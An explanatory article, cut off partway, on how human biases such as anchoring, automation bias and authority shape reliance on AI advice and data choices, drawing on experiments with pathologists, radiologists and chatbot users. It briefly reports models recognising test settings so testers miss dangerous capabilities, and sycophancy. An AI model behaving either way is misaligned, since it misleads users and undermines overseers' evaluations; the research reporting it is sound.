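# How human cognitive biases shape trust in AI outputs and the choice of training and evaluation data

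## What counts as a bias in trusting AI or choosing data, and how is it measured?

Cognitive biases are systematic departures of human judgement from what the available evidence supports. Psychologists have studied them intensively since the 1970s, mostly in people who estimated frequencies, weighed arguments or took advice from one another. When people use or build artificial intelligence (AI), these biases affect two kinds of decision. People who receive an AI system's output, such as a diagnosis or a translation, decide whether to accept it. People who build and test AI systems decide which data to use, and often create some of it themselves by labelling examples. Misjudging a dataset can do wider damage than misjudging a single output, because it can affect every answer the system later gives.

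Most current AI systems learn from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts many internal numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples, so gaps and mistakes in the examples tend to reappear in the system.

Evaluation data are examples that developers hold back from training and use later to test the system. Training and evaluation data have to stay separate because a system can score well on examples it has already seen by memorising them. A test result also holds only for conditions like those of the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.

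A benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that many groups use to compare their systems. Human labellers supply the answers that count as correct, for example by marking the tumour cells in an image or deciding whether a comment is abusive. For chatbots, raters often read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train models on records of these choices, known as preference data.

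*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that involved both trusting AI and choosing data. In it, 28 trained pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI program's estimate in view. To make the program, the researchers took a public set of breast-cancer images in which people had already marked the cells, and merged the original categories into "tumour" and "non-tumour". They divided the images at random into training, validation and test portions, trained five versions of the program and kept the one that scored best on the test portion. They then ran it on 20 images from three datasets. It was highly accurate on about half of these and made substantial errors on the rest, which the researchers attributed to differences between the datasets.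 Earlier choices about images and labels had already determined where the program would fail when the pathologists decided how far to follow it.

### Confirmation, availability and authority

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of several decades of psychological research, uses the term to mean "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". A person with the bias looks for evidence that fits a belief, accepts such evidence more readily, or gives it more weight than it deserves. The word "unwitting" excludes the work of a trial lawyer, who knowingly picks evidence for one side as part of the job. Nickerson conceded that unwitting and deliberate selection are hard to tell apart in practice. The distinction matters for AI developers, who may have commercial reasons to publish the tests on which their product does well.

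People show the bias even when they have no stake in the answer. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960, participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets and being told whether each one fit. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed only triplets that matched their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. If the real rule was "any increasing numbers", all of these triplets fit, so participants could not learn from these tests that their guess was wrong. Someone who tests a new AI system only on questions they expect it to answer well makes the same mistake.

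Nickerson also described the error more exactly in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The higher the ratio, the more the evidence supports the hypothesis. People tend to consider only how well the evidence fits their own hypothesis and neglect how well it fits the alternative. When the ratio is close to 1, the evidence is almost worthless, however well it fits their hypothesis.

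Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut usually works because frequent things are generally easier to recall, but it leads to availability bias when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 judged first place more likely for most of the letters, because it is far easier to search memory for words that begin with K than for words with K in third place. In other versions of the study, payment for accuracy made no difference. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman added other things that make examples easier to recall, including fame,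 vividness and recency. For example, seeing an overturned car by the road temporarily raises a driver's estimate of the risk of accidents.

Deference to authority means accepting a claim because of its source's standing, beyond what the source's record warrants. In their classic study, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics and varied only the name at the end. For example, an article on whether an atomic submarine was feasible was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Averaged over the topics, a net 23.0% of cases moved towards the article's position when the source was one that most students trusted, against 6.6% when it was one they distrusted. Students learned the facts in the articles equally well in both conditions. The pattern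 did not hold for the article on the future of cinemas, where a gossip columnist shifted slightly more opinions than *Fortune* magazine did.

That result shows that a source can influence people, which is not in itself a bias. Oppenheimer knew more about atomic engines than the editors of *Pravda*, so a student with no other information had good reason to believe him over them. Deference becomes a bias when the source's reputation is irrelevant to the question or outweighs better evidence the person has. Obedience is different, because people can follow orders without believing what they are told. In Milgram's (1963) *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, an experimenter ordered 40 participants to give what they thought were electric shocks, and 26 went to the highest level while 14 broke off. An employee whose manager requires the use of an AI tool may likewise use it without trusting it.

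In Hovland and Weiss's study, the source's standing and the reader's prior opinion both affected judgements of the same text. The students were asked whether the author's conclusion followed from the facts. For trusted sources, 71.7% of those who had already agreed with the article's position thought it did, against 50.0% of those who had disagreed or had no view.

### Anchoring and automation bias

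Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to whatever number they start from. In the best-known demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman report in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants, so they could see that the number was random. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25% in groups that saw 10 and 45% in groups that saw 65.

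Anchoring can lead people to give AI advice too much or too little weight. Someone who sees the AI's estimate before forming their own may not adjust far enough away from it. Someone who has already written down an estimate may anchor on that instead and adjust too little toward the advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) lists this as one explanation for the common finding that people discount advice. The order in which a screen presents information therefore affects which error is more likely.

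Automation bias means following an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a pathologist lowers a correct estimate because the program's figure was too low. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because they relied on the system to flag it and it didn't. Studies in which the AI always offers an answer can detect only commission errors. Detecting omission errors requires cases in which the system gives no alert and people could wrongly take that to mean there is no problem.

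The term describes behaviour without specifying its cause. A pathologist who accepts a wrong figure may have deferred to the program's reputation, anchored on the number, welcomed it because it matched a hunch, or simply rushed. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on machine advice as one facet of automation bias, and they distinguish both from confirmation bias, in which people handle evidence selectively. Availability bias can act earlier, when a person judges the system by the few successes or mistakes that come easily to mind. Researchers can't separate these causes by counting the wrong answers people accept. They need an experiment that varies one cause while holding the others constant.

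The opposite error also has a name. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative.

The same terms can describe how people choose data, if applied carefully. Suppose a team needs images to test a skin-cancer detector. If its members pick a collection because they happen to remember it, and assume that it represents patients in general, that is availability bias. If they accept its labels without checking because a famous laboratory released it, they may be deferring to authority. They show confirmation bias if they choose tests they expect their own model to pass without noticing the pattern. Doing so deliberately to promote the model is not a cognitive bias. If they know the collection's faults but use it because it is free and ready to download, they have made a convenience selection. That choice can harm patients as much as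 the others, but it involves no error of memory or judgement, so teaching the team about cognitive bias would not prevent it.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is what a person does with advice. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a review of how people decide with the help of large language models, treats reliance as behaviour that trust influences. But people sometimes take advice from a system they have reservations about, perhaps because they are short of time, and a person who thinks highly of a system may still routinely check its work. Researchers measure trust by asking questions and reliance by watching decisions, so a survey in which people report distrust of AI does not show that they ignore its advice.

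The right level of reliance on AI depends on the situation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition on which people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. A researcher who knows the right answers can measure both by counting how often each happens. But these definitions classify decisions by whether the advice turned out to be correct, so everyone who accepts a wrong answer has over-relied, including people who had no way to tell it was wrong.

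### Weight of advice

For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice. A participant gives a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covered:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees the program's estimate of 40% and settles on 28%. The weight of advice is (28 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean that the pathologist ignored the program's estimate, and a weight of 1 would mean that the pathologist adopted it.

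The literature often takes 0.5 as the rational weight to give advice, because averaging two equally good estimates with independent errors partly cancels those errors. If two judges are each typically off by 10 points, their average will typically be off by about 7. On average, people move less than halfway toward the advice. The figure most often quoted is about 30%, and *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an early review that put it between 20% and 30%. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants and found an average of 39%. They also found signs that studies with low values had gone unpublished, so the true average may be somewhat lower.

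What participants heard about the adviser affected how far they moved towards the advice more than any other factor Bailey and colleagues could test. They moved 32% of the way when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Age and gender made no detectable difference. When participants had no useful information about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55% on matters of opinion or forecast. Most of the advice in these studies came from other people or was presented as theirs, so the averages are only a rough guide to how people treat advice from machines. In a study cited by Rosbach and colleagues, general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI program moved an average of about 54% of the way towards its advice.

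The best weight depends on how good the adviser is, so neither 0.39 nor 0.54 shows a bias by itself. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, compared averaging with two other strategies, choosing the better estimate and weighting the two by relative ability. Suppose a person's estimates are typically off by 10 points and an AI's by 5, again with independent errors. The best weight on the AI's estimate is 10² ÷ (10² + 5²), or 0.8, which gives a typical error of about 4.5 points. A person who splits the difference will be off by about 5.6 points, which is worse than copying the AI. If the two error sizes are swapped, the best weight is 0.2, and an even split gives the advice far too much influence.

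The measure has some technical weaknesses too. A person may move away from the advice, which gives a negative value, or overshoot it, which gives a value above 1. Such cases are rare, perhaps fewer than one in twenty, but researchers commonly trim them to 0 or 1. Bailey and colleagues point out that counting movement away from advice as zero tilts the average towards finding that people take it. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always falls between 0 and 1:

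|final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The variant ignores whether a person moved toward the advice or away from it. If the pathologist in the example had reacted against the program and dropped from 20% to 10%, the standard weight would be −0.5, but the variant would give 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25, which looks like mild acceptance. Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 0.4 can result from everyone moving four tenths of the distance or from four people in ten adopting the advice and six ignoring it.

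The formula also has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by zero. This gap matters more for confirmation bias, since the formula cannot measure cases in which the AI tells people what they already think. To study those cases, researchers have to use other measures, such as whether the person became more confident or stopped checking.

### Negative consultations

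Many decisions have a right and a wrong answer, so researchers can count how often advice reverses a person's judgement. A negative consultation is a reversal in which a person gives up a correct first judgement to follow wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. For example, a pathologist working alone might correctly estimate 30%, but estimate 20% when shown the program's estimate of 15%. This counts as a negative consultation because the pathologist's estimate moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one. A change to 26% would not count, even though the advice had affected the estimate.

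The negative consultation rate is the number of these cases divided by some total, so it depends on which total is used. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all judgements made with the AI and got about 7%. Suppose that in 100 such judgements the AI is wrong 20 times, that the person had been right on their own in 12 of those 20, and that they switch to the AI's answer in 6 of those 12. The rate is then 6% of all judgements, but 50% of the judgements in which this mistake was possible. Both figures are correct, so a reader comparing two studies has to know which one each reports.

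Some reversals may also have nothing to do with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues collected the unaided and aided estimates at least two weeks apart, and a person who looks twice at a borderline image may land on different sides of the threshold without any advice. The rate also leaves out the harm done when a person's first judgement is wrong and the AI makes the same mistake, because nothing reverses. Researchers call this false confirmation and have to count it separately.

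### When agreement is good evidence

A person who grows more confident when an AI gives the same answer is responding correctly to evidence, provided their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to fail on the questions the person gets wrong. Suppose the person is right on 70% of a series of yes/no questions and the AI on 80%. With independent errors, both are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. They therefore agree in 62% of cases, and when they agree, they are right about 90% of the time (56/62).

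This assumes that the person's and the AI's errors are independent. If the same questions mislead them both, they could both be wrong in 15% of cases instead of 6%, without any change in the overall accuracy of either.

| Out of 100 yes/no questions | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 5 |
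| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |
| Right when they agree | 56 of 62 (90%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| AI right when they disagree | 24 of 38 (63%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The person and the AI now agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. When they agree, the answer is right about 81% of the time, barely more often than the AI's answers overall (80%). If the person missed every question that the AI missed, the answers they agreed on would be right only 78% of the time, slightly less often than the AI's answers overall.

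Nickerson's likelihood ratio explains the difference. With independent errors, the AI gives the same answer as the person 80% of the time when the person is right and 20% of the time when the person is wrong, a ratio of 4 to 1. With overlapping errors, the figures are 93% and 50%, a ratio below 2 to 1. If an AI always echoed the user, the ratio would be 1 to 1, and its agreement would leave the person's chance of being right at the original 70%. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, moves real systems toward that ratio.

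People are poor at noticing this. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman observed that consistent information makes people confident, though it is often consistent because its sources overlap. Redundancy, they wrote, "decreases accuracy even as it increases confidence". A doctor and a diagnostic program may agree because both are right, or because the program learned from labels supplied by doctors with the same training. Agreement is also weaker evidence on a yes/no question, where two wrong answers always match, than on a question with four options, where they often differ. If wrong answers in the example were spread evenly and independently over three wrong options, the agreed answer would be right about 97% of the time.

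### A standard for calling reliance biased

The same figures show a difficulty in counting errors. In the independent case, the AI is right in 63% of disagreements. A person who cannot tell when it is right does best to follow it every time, which raises their accuracy from 70% to 80%. They will also give up a correct answer for a wrong one in 14 cases out of 100. This negative consultation rate of 14% is twice what Rosbach and colleagues measured, yet it results from the best policy available to the person. To avoid all negative consultations, they would have to ignore the AI whenever it disagreed with them, losing 24 corrections to avoid 14 mistakes.

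An error alone therefore doesn't show a bias. We have to judge the decision against what the person could have known at the time: how accurate the system usually is, how accurate they are themselves, and what signs the particular case offered. Suppose our person is looking at a slide with an unusual stain, and knows that the program is right only half the time on such slides. If the program's errors and the person's are still independent, the program is right only about 30% of the time when the two disagree. Anyone who follows it anyway, without some further reason, has set aside evidence they had, which is what "bias" should mean. We should also consider how hard it was to check. A doctor who could have confirmed a doubtful result in ten seconds had less reason to skip the check than one who would have needed a second biopsy.

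Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) built a standard of this kind in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. In two experiments, 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, stated their confidence, saw the judgement and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers, and then decided again. For each trial, the researchers calculated the best possible final answer from the information the participant had then. Participants adjusted to the adviser's quality, and most advice helped them, but they still fell well short of the best answer, mainly because they gave their own judgement too much weight. The shortfall was worst with the better advisers. It persisted when the researchers told participants how accurate they and the adviser were, so not knowing this was not the explanation. Measured against a fair standard, the bias in this experiment was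 therefore towards relying too little on advice. The task was a simple perceptual one with feedback after every trial, which few chatbot users get.

When nobody can calculate the best answer, researchers can test for bias by changing something that should make no difference and checking whether judgements change. In the wheel of fortune experiment, the number carried no information, so any influence it had was an error, whatever the right percentage was. Experiments on AI advice can keep an answer's content fixed and change its wording or the label on it. A change in judgement is weaker evidence of bias when the altered feature could be informative, as a source's name often is.

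No such calculation exists for the choice of data, and the standard is less exact. It depends on what a team could have learned, with reasonable effort, about how well the data suit its purpose. A team that treats images as typical of all patients, even though the documentation states that they come from a single hospital, has ignored available evidence. If a third of the labels are wrong and nobody outside the original project could have discovered this, a team that trusted them was not biased, although the resulting system will be just as faulty.

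## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

Published estimates range from about 7% to about 80%. The people and tasks differ between studies, but much of the gap arises because researchers count different things. The lowest and highest estimates both date from 2026. The research began decades earlier in aviation, with the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka.

### Early evidence from aviation and medicine

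Some of the early experiments took place in flight simulators. According to *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, people showed less automation bias when experimenters made them responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Two-person crews were just as prone to the bias as people working alone.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that attention explains much of the effect. They argued that people with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling well, so they notice its failures late or not at all. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift.

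Distraction can't be the whole explanation, however. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a research review, found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. A doctor with nothing else to do may still accept a wrong suggestion if checking it would take as much work as making the diagnosis from scratch. The review also found that few studies had tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

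In medicine, the standard reference is *Automation bias*, a 2011 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt that focuses on healthcare. In the reviewed studies that counted negative consultations, users changed a correct decision to a wrong one after receiving advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Another widely quoted figure is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Rosbach and colleagues credit this figure to Lyell and Coiera, while other summaries credit Goddard and colleagues. The increase is relative, so if doctors working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

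These figures mostly concern errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) also examined what happens when a system fails to give an alert. Correct alerts about unsafe prescriptions cut errors sharply, but false alerts and missing alerts both caused new ones. Making the prescribing task more complex had no effect.

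### Pathologists and radiologists

In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, made 560 judgements with an AI program's estimate in view. In 67 of these, the expert's first estimate and the program's were on opposite sides of the 25% threshold, and the expert switched to the program's side. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Those 38 negative consultations were 7% of the judgements, which is within the range found in older medical studies.

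The experts' estimates still improved on average. With unlimited time, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points alone to 11.7 with the program. With a ten-second countdown, it fell from 15.3 points to 12.2. The average improved even though switches across the threshold that matters for DNA sequencing did slightly more harm than good, because an average can improve through many small corrections, most of which don't cross the threshold. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since every expert had already judged the same images once.

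In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the program's had 0.44. The experts still moved towards the program's estimate when it was worse than their own, but by less than when it was better.

Radiologists in another experiment were much easier to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,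 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

This drop overstates the harm from wrong advice. It compares wrong advice with right advice, so it also includes what people gained from right advice. Measuring the harm alone requires a comparison with people who got no advice.

### Chatbots and reasoning puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) made that comparison in three experiments with 1,372 people, who tried to solve seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

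In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one for each puzzle, at random, with a short explanation. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

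People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 14. The averages for the chatbot groups include people who never opened the chat, so reading its answer probably had a larger effect than these differences suggest.

Some of the 80% who followed the chatbot's wrong answers would have been wrong without it, because many people give those same answers unaided. If the people who consulted it would have done as well alone as the unaided group, about 46 of every 100 who received a wrong answer would have been right alone, and at most 20 were right after consulting it. On that assumption, about 26 people answered wrongly because of the chatbot, and the other 54 of the 80 who followed it would have been wrong anyway. The true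 number misled may be lower, because people who ask for help are probably less sure of the answer than those who don't.

Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, when people consulted a chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave classify every case of following the wrong answer as "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they didn't observe people's reasoning, and some people may have worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake themselves.

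### Giving up "I don't know"

The puzzles didn't let people decline to answer, which is a sensible response to uncertainty. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

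In four of the experiments people chose whether to ask the AI, and in the fifth its answer appeared automatically, but the results were similar. When nothing depended on accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. The table gives the results of an experiment with 843 people, some of whom earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

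| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, without AI | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| No payment, with AI | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| Payment, without AI | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| Payment, with AI | 16% | 76% | 8% |

Among unpaid participants, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and about 17 from people who would otherwise have been right.

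Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, since the advice was usually wrong, people can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool. Participants had no obvious way to know that the researchers had picked questions this model gets wrong, and anyone who had found chatbots reliable on film trivia had some reason to expect a good answer. The lost correct answers are better evidence of bias. A person who remembered the team's red and white shirts had reason to doubt a chatbot that named another colour, and apparently some people set such evidence aside.

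People with AI were also more confident in their answers. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in only one experiment. Among unpaid participants, those without AI averaged 30 on a 100-point scale and those with it averaged 76. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, confidence rose from 65 to 77 with AI, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their third experiment asked about confidence after every puzzle, and people were no less confident when the chatbot had given them a wrong answer than a right one.

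Clinicians show a similar pattern. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even when they had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one, and about a third of cases involved an unjustified increase in confidence. If people feel equally sure whether or not the AI has misled them, they can't use their confidence to decide when to check its advice.

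### Why 7% and 80% do not conflict

The pathologists' 7% and the puzzle-solvers' 80% are calculated differently. The 7% is the share of all judgements made with AI in which a pathologist who had first been right switched to the AI's wrong answer. The 80% is the share of wrong chatbot answers that people followed after choosing to consult it, and can include cases where the person would have been wrong anyway.

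Shaw and Nave's first experiment can produce either figure. The chatbot was wrong on about half the puzzles, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those, which is enough to work out the other rates:

| What is counted | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed | Puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong and the person consulted it | 80% |
| Wrong answers followed | All puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong | 42% |
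| Wrong answers followed | All puzzles with the chatbot available | 21% |
| Correct answers lost | All puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong | 14% |
| Correct answers lost | All puzzles with the chatbot available | 7% |

The last row is the closest equivalent to the pathologists' negative consultation rate. It is a net figure calculated from the difference between two groups, so the number of individual reversals could be higher. The two rates match exactly by coincidence, because both depend on how often the AI was wrong. If Shaw and Nave's chatbot had been wrong on a tenth of the puzzles and people had behaved the same way, the 7% would have fallen to about 1.4%, but the 80% would not have changed.

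The experiments also differed in ways that changing the denominator cannot correct for. The pathologists were doing a task they knew from their work, while the puzzle-solvers faced questions designed to mislead them. The pathologists saw the program's estimate every time, but the puzzle-solvers could ask for advice when they felt stuck, which is when people are least able to spot a mistake. A pathologist could also move halfway towards a wrong estimate and still end up on the right side of the threshold, which was not possible with the puzzles.

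The 7% figure can't show that experts are good at resisting wrong advice, because Rosbach and colleagues do not report how often a pathologist working alone was right while the program was on the wrong side of the threshold. If this happened in 76 of the 560 judgements, the pathologists gave in half the time. If it happened in 190, they gave in a fifth of the time.

### Time pressure, experience and incentives

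Neither of the two main experiments clearly showed that people follow more wrong advice when they are in a hurry. The pathologists made 19 negative consultations in 280 judgements with the ten-second countdown, and 19 in 280 without it. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed 72% of its wrong answers when they had 30 seconds per puzzle and 75% when they had no time limit.

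Time pressure did move the pathologists slightly further towards the program's estimates, with average reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their negative consultations also looked more serious. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but each group had only 19 widely scattered cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

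In the puzzle experiment, time pressure mainly hurt people's own reasoning, lowering their accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot regularly still solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, but only 12% when it was wrong. A hurried person thus has more to gain from good advice and is less able to correct bad advice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that other research does link time pressure to more automation bias, particularly in ambiguous or rare cases. A countdown on a single image may not reproduce the pressure of a day with too many patients.

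Experience gives clearer but incomplete protection. Among the pathologists, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, so experts with over 15 years scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. The more experienced pathologists relied less on both good and bad advice, so they may also have rejected some useful corrections. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misrated most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. In the puzzle experiments, people with higher scores on a short intelligence test were better at rejecting wrong answers, and people who said they trusted AI were worse at it.

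Payment and feedback together helped people catch a chatbot's errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Since the same people got both the payment and the feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered.

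However, these participants also did much better without the chatbot. On the one puzzle that each person solved alone, accuracy was 64% with payment and feedback and 42% without. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 46% and 31%, respectively. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the motivated group and about 12 in the control group. Motivation made people more accurate in every condition, but there is no sign that it reduced the effect of wrong advice.

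Payment alone had a smaller effect on the film questions. When money was at stake, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't, and gave more correct answers. They still rarely declined to answer, although declining was free and a wrong answer cost 10 cents. Based on the figures in the first table, the average person lost about 6 cents per question with AI and about half a cent without it. Larger stakes might change behaviour more, since these sums were tiny.

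### Does access to AI leave people worse off?

All of these experiments used an AI that was wrong more often than people would expect of a good current system. It was wrong on about half of the puzzles, 12 of 40 mammograms and almost all of the film questions. Experiments like these measure how often people miss an error when the AI makes one, but whether AI does more harm than good also depends on how often it makes errors.

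Shaw and Nave's results allow a rough calculation. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, the average change in accuracy is:

25.2*p* − 14.3(1 − *p*)

This is positive whenever *p* is above about 0.36. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would raise average accuracy from 46% to about 69%, even if people who consulted it still followed four out of five of its wrong answers.

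*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a similar result from an experiment on reading X-rays. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, so on average they would benefit from an AI that was right more than about 26% of the time. Students lost more when the AI was wrong (9.6 points) and gained 13.0 points when it was right, so on average they would benefit only if it was right more than about 42% of the time.

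In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues asked three newer models the same six film questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right by the researchers' answer key. Someone who copied either model would have scored 83%, three times the score of people without AI. The original experiment therefore can't show that chatbots make people worse at film trivia, and Marcoccia and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate the accuracy of AI assistants.

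These calculations assume that people would treat a more reliable AI the same way, which is doubtful. If people are least likely to catch errors in systems that are usually reliable, the experiments may understate how often they would follow a rare mistake. But someone who followed every answer would be as accurate as the AI, so they would be worse off on average only if the AI was less accurate than they were alone.

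Following an AI's advice can easily lead to more errors in a group of unusual cases, even when the AI is more accurate overall. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80% of both ordinary and unusual cases correctly, while an AI is right on 98% of 900 ordinary cases and 40% of 100 unusual ones. If the doctor always follows the AI, correct diagnoses rise from 800 to 922 overall but fall from 80 to 40 among the patients with unusual cases. For those patients, the doctor's ability to detect the AI's errors matters more than the AI's average accuracy. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns of this situation, in which a usually reliable system keeps making confident predictions on an unfamiliar kind of input.

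Following a wrong output can have serious consequences in clinical practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians caught a much larger share of errors than the puzzle-solvers did, but the electrocardiogram software was far older than today's chatbots. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a more recent randomised trial that found automation bias in physicians who made diagnoses with a language model.

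## What makes an AI answer seem authoritative?

When people can't check an AI's answer directly, they judge it by signs such as how confident it sounds, whether it cites sources and what label it carries. Some experiments on these signs count how often people accept wrong answers, while others measure only how much people say they trust the answers.

### Confident and hedged wording

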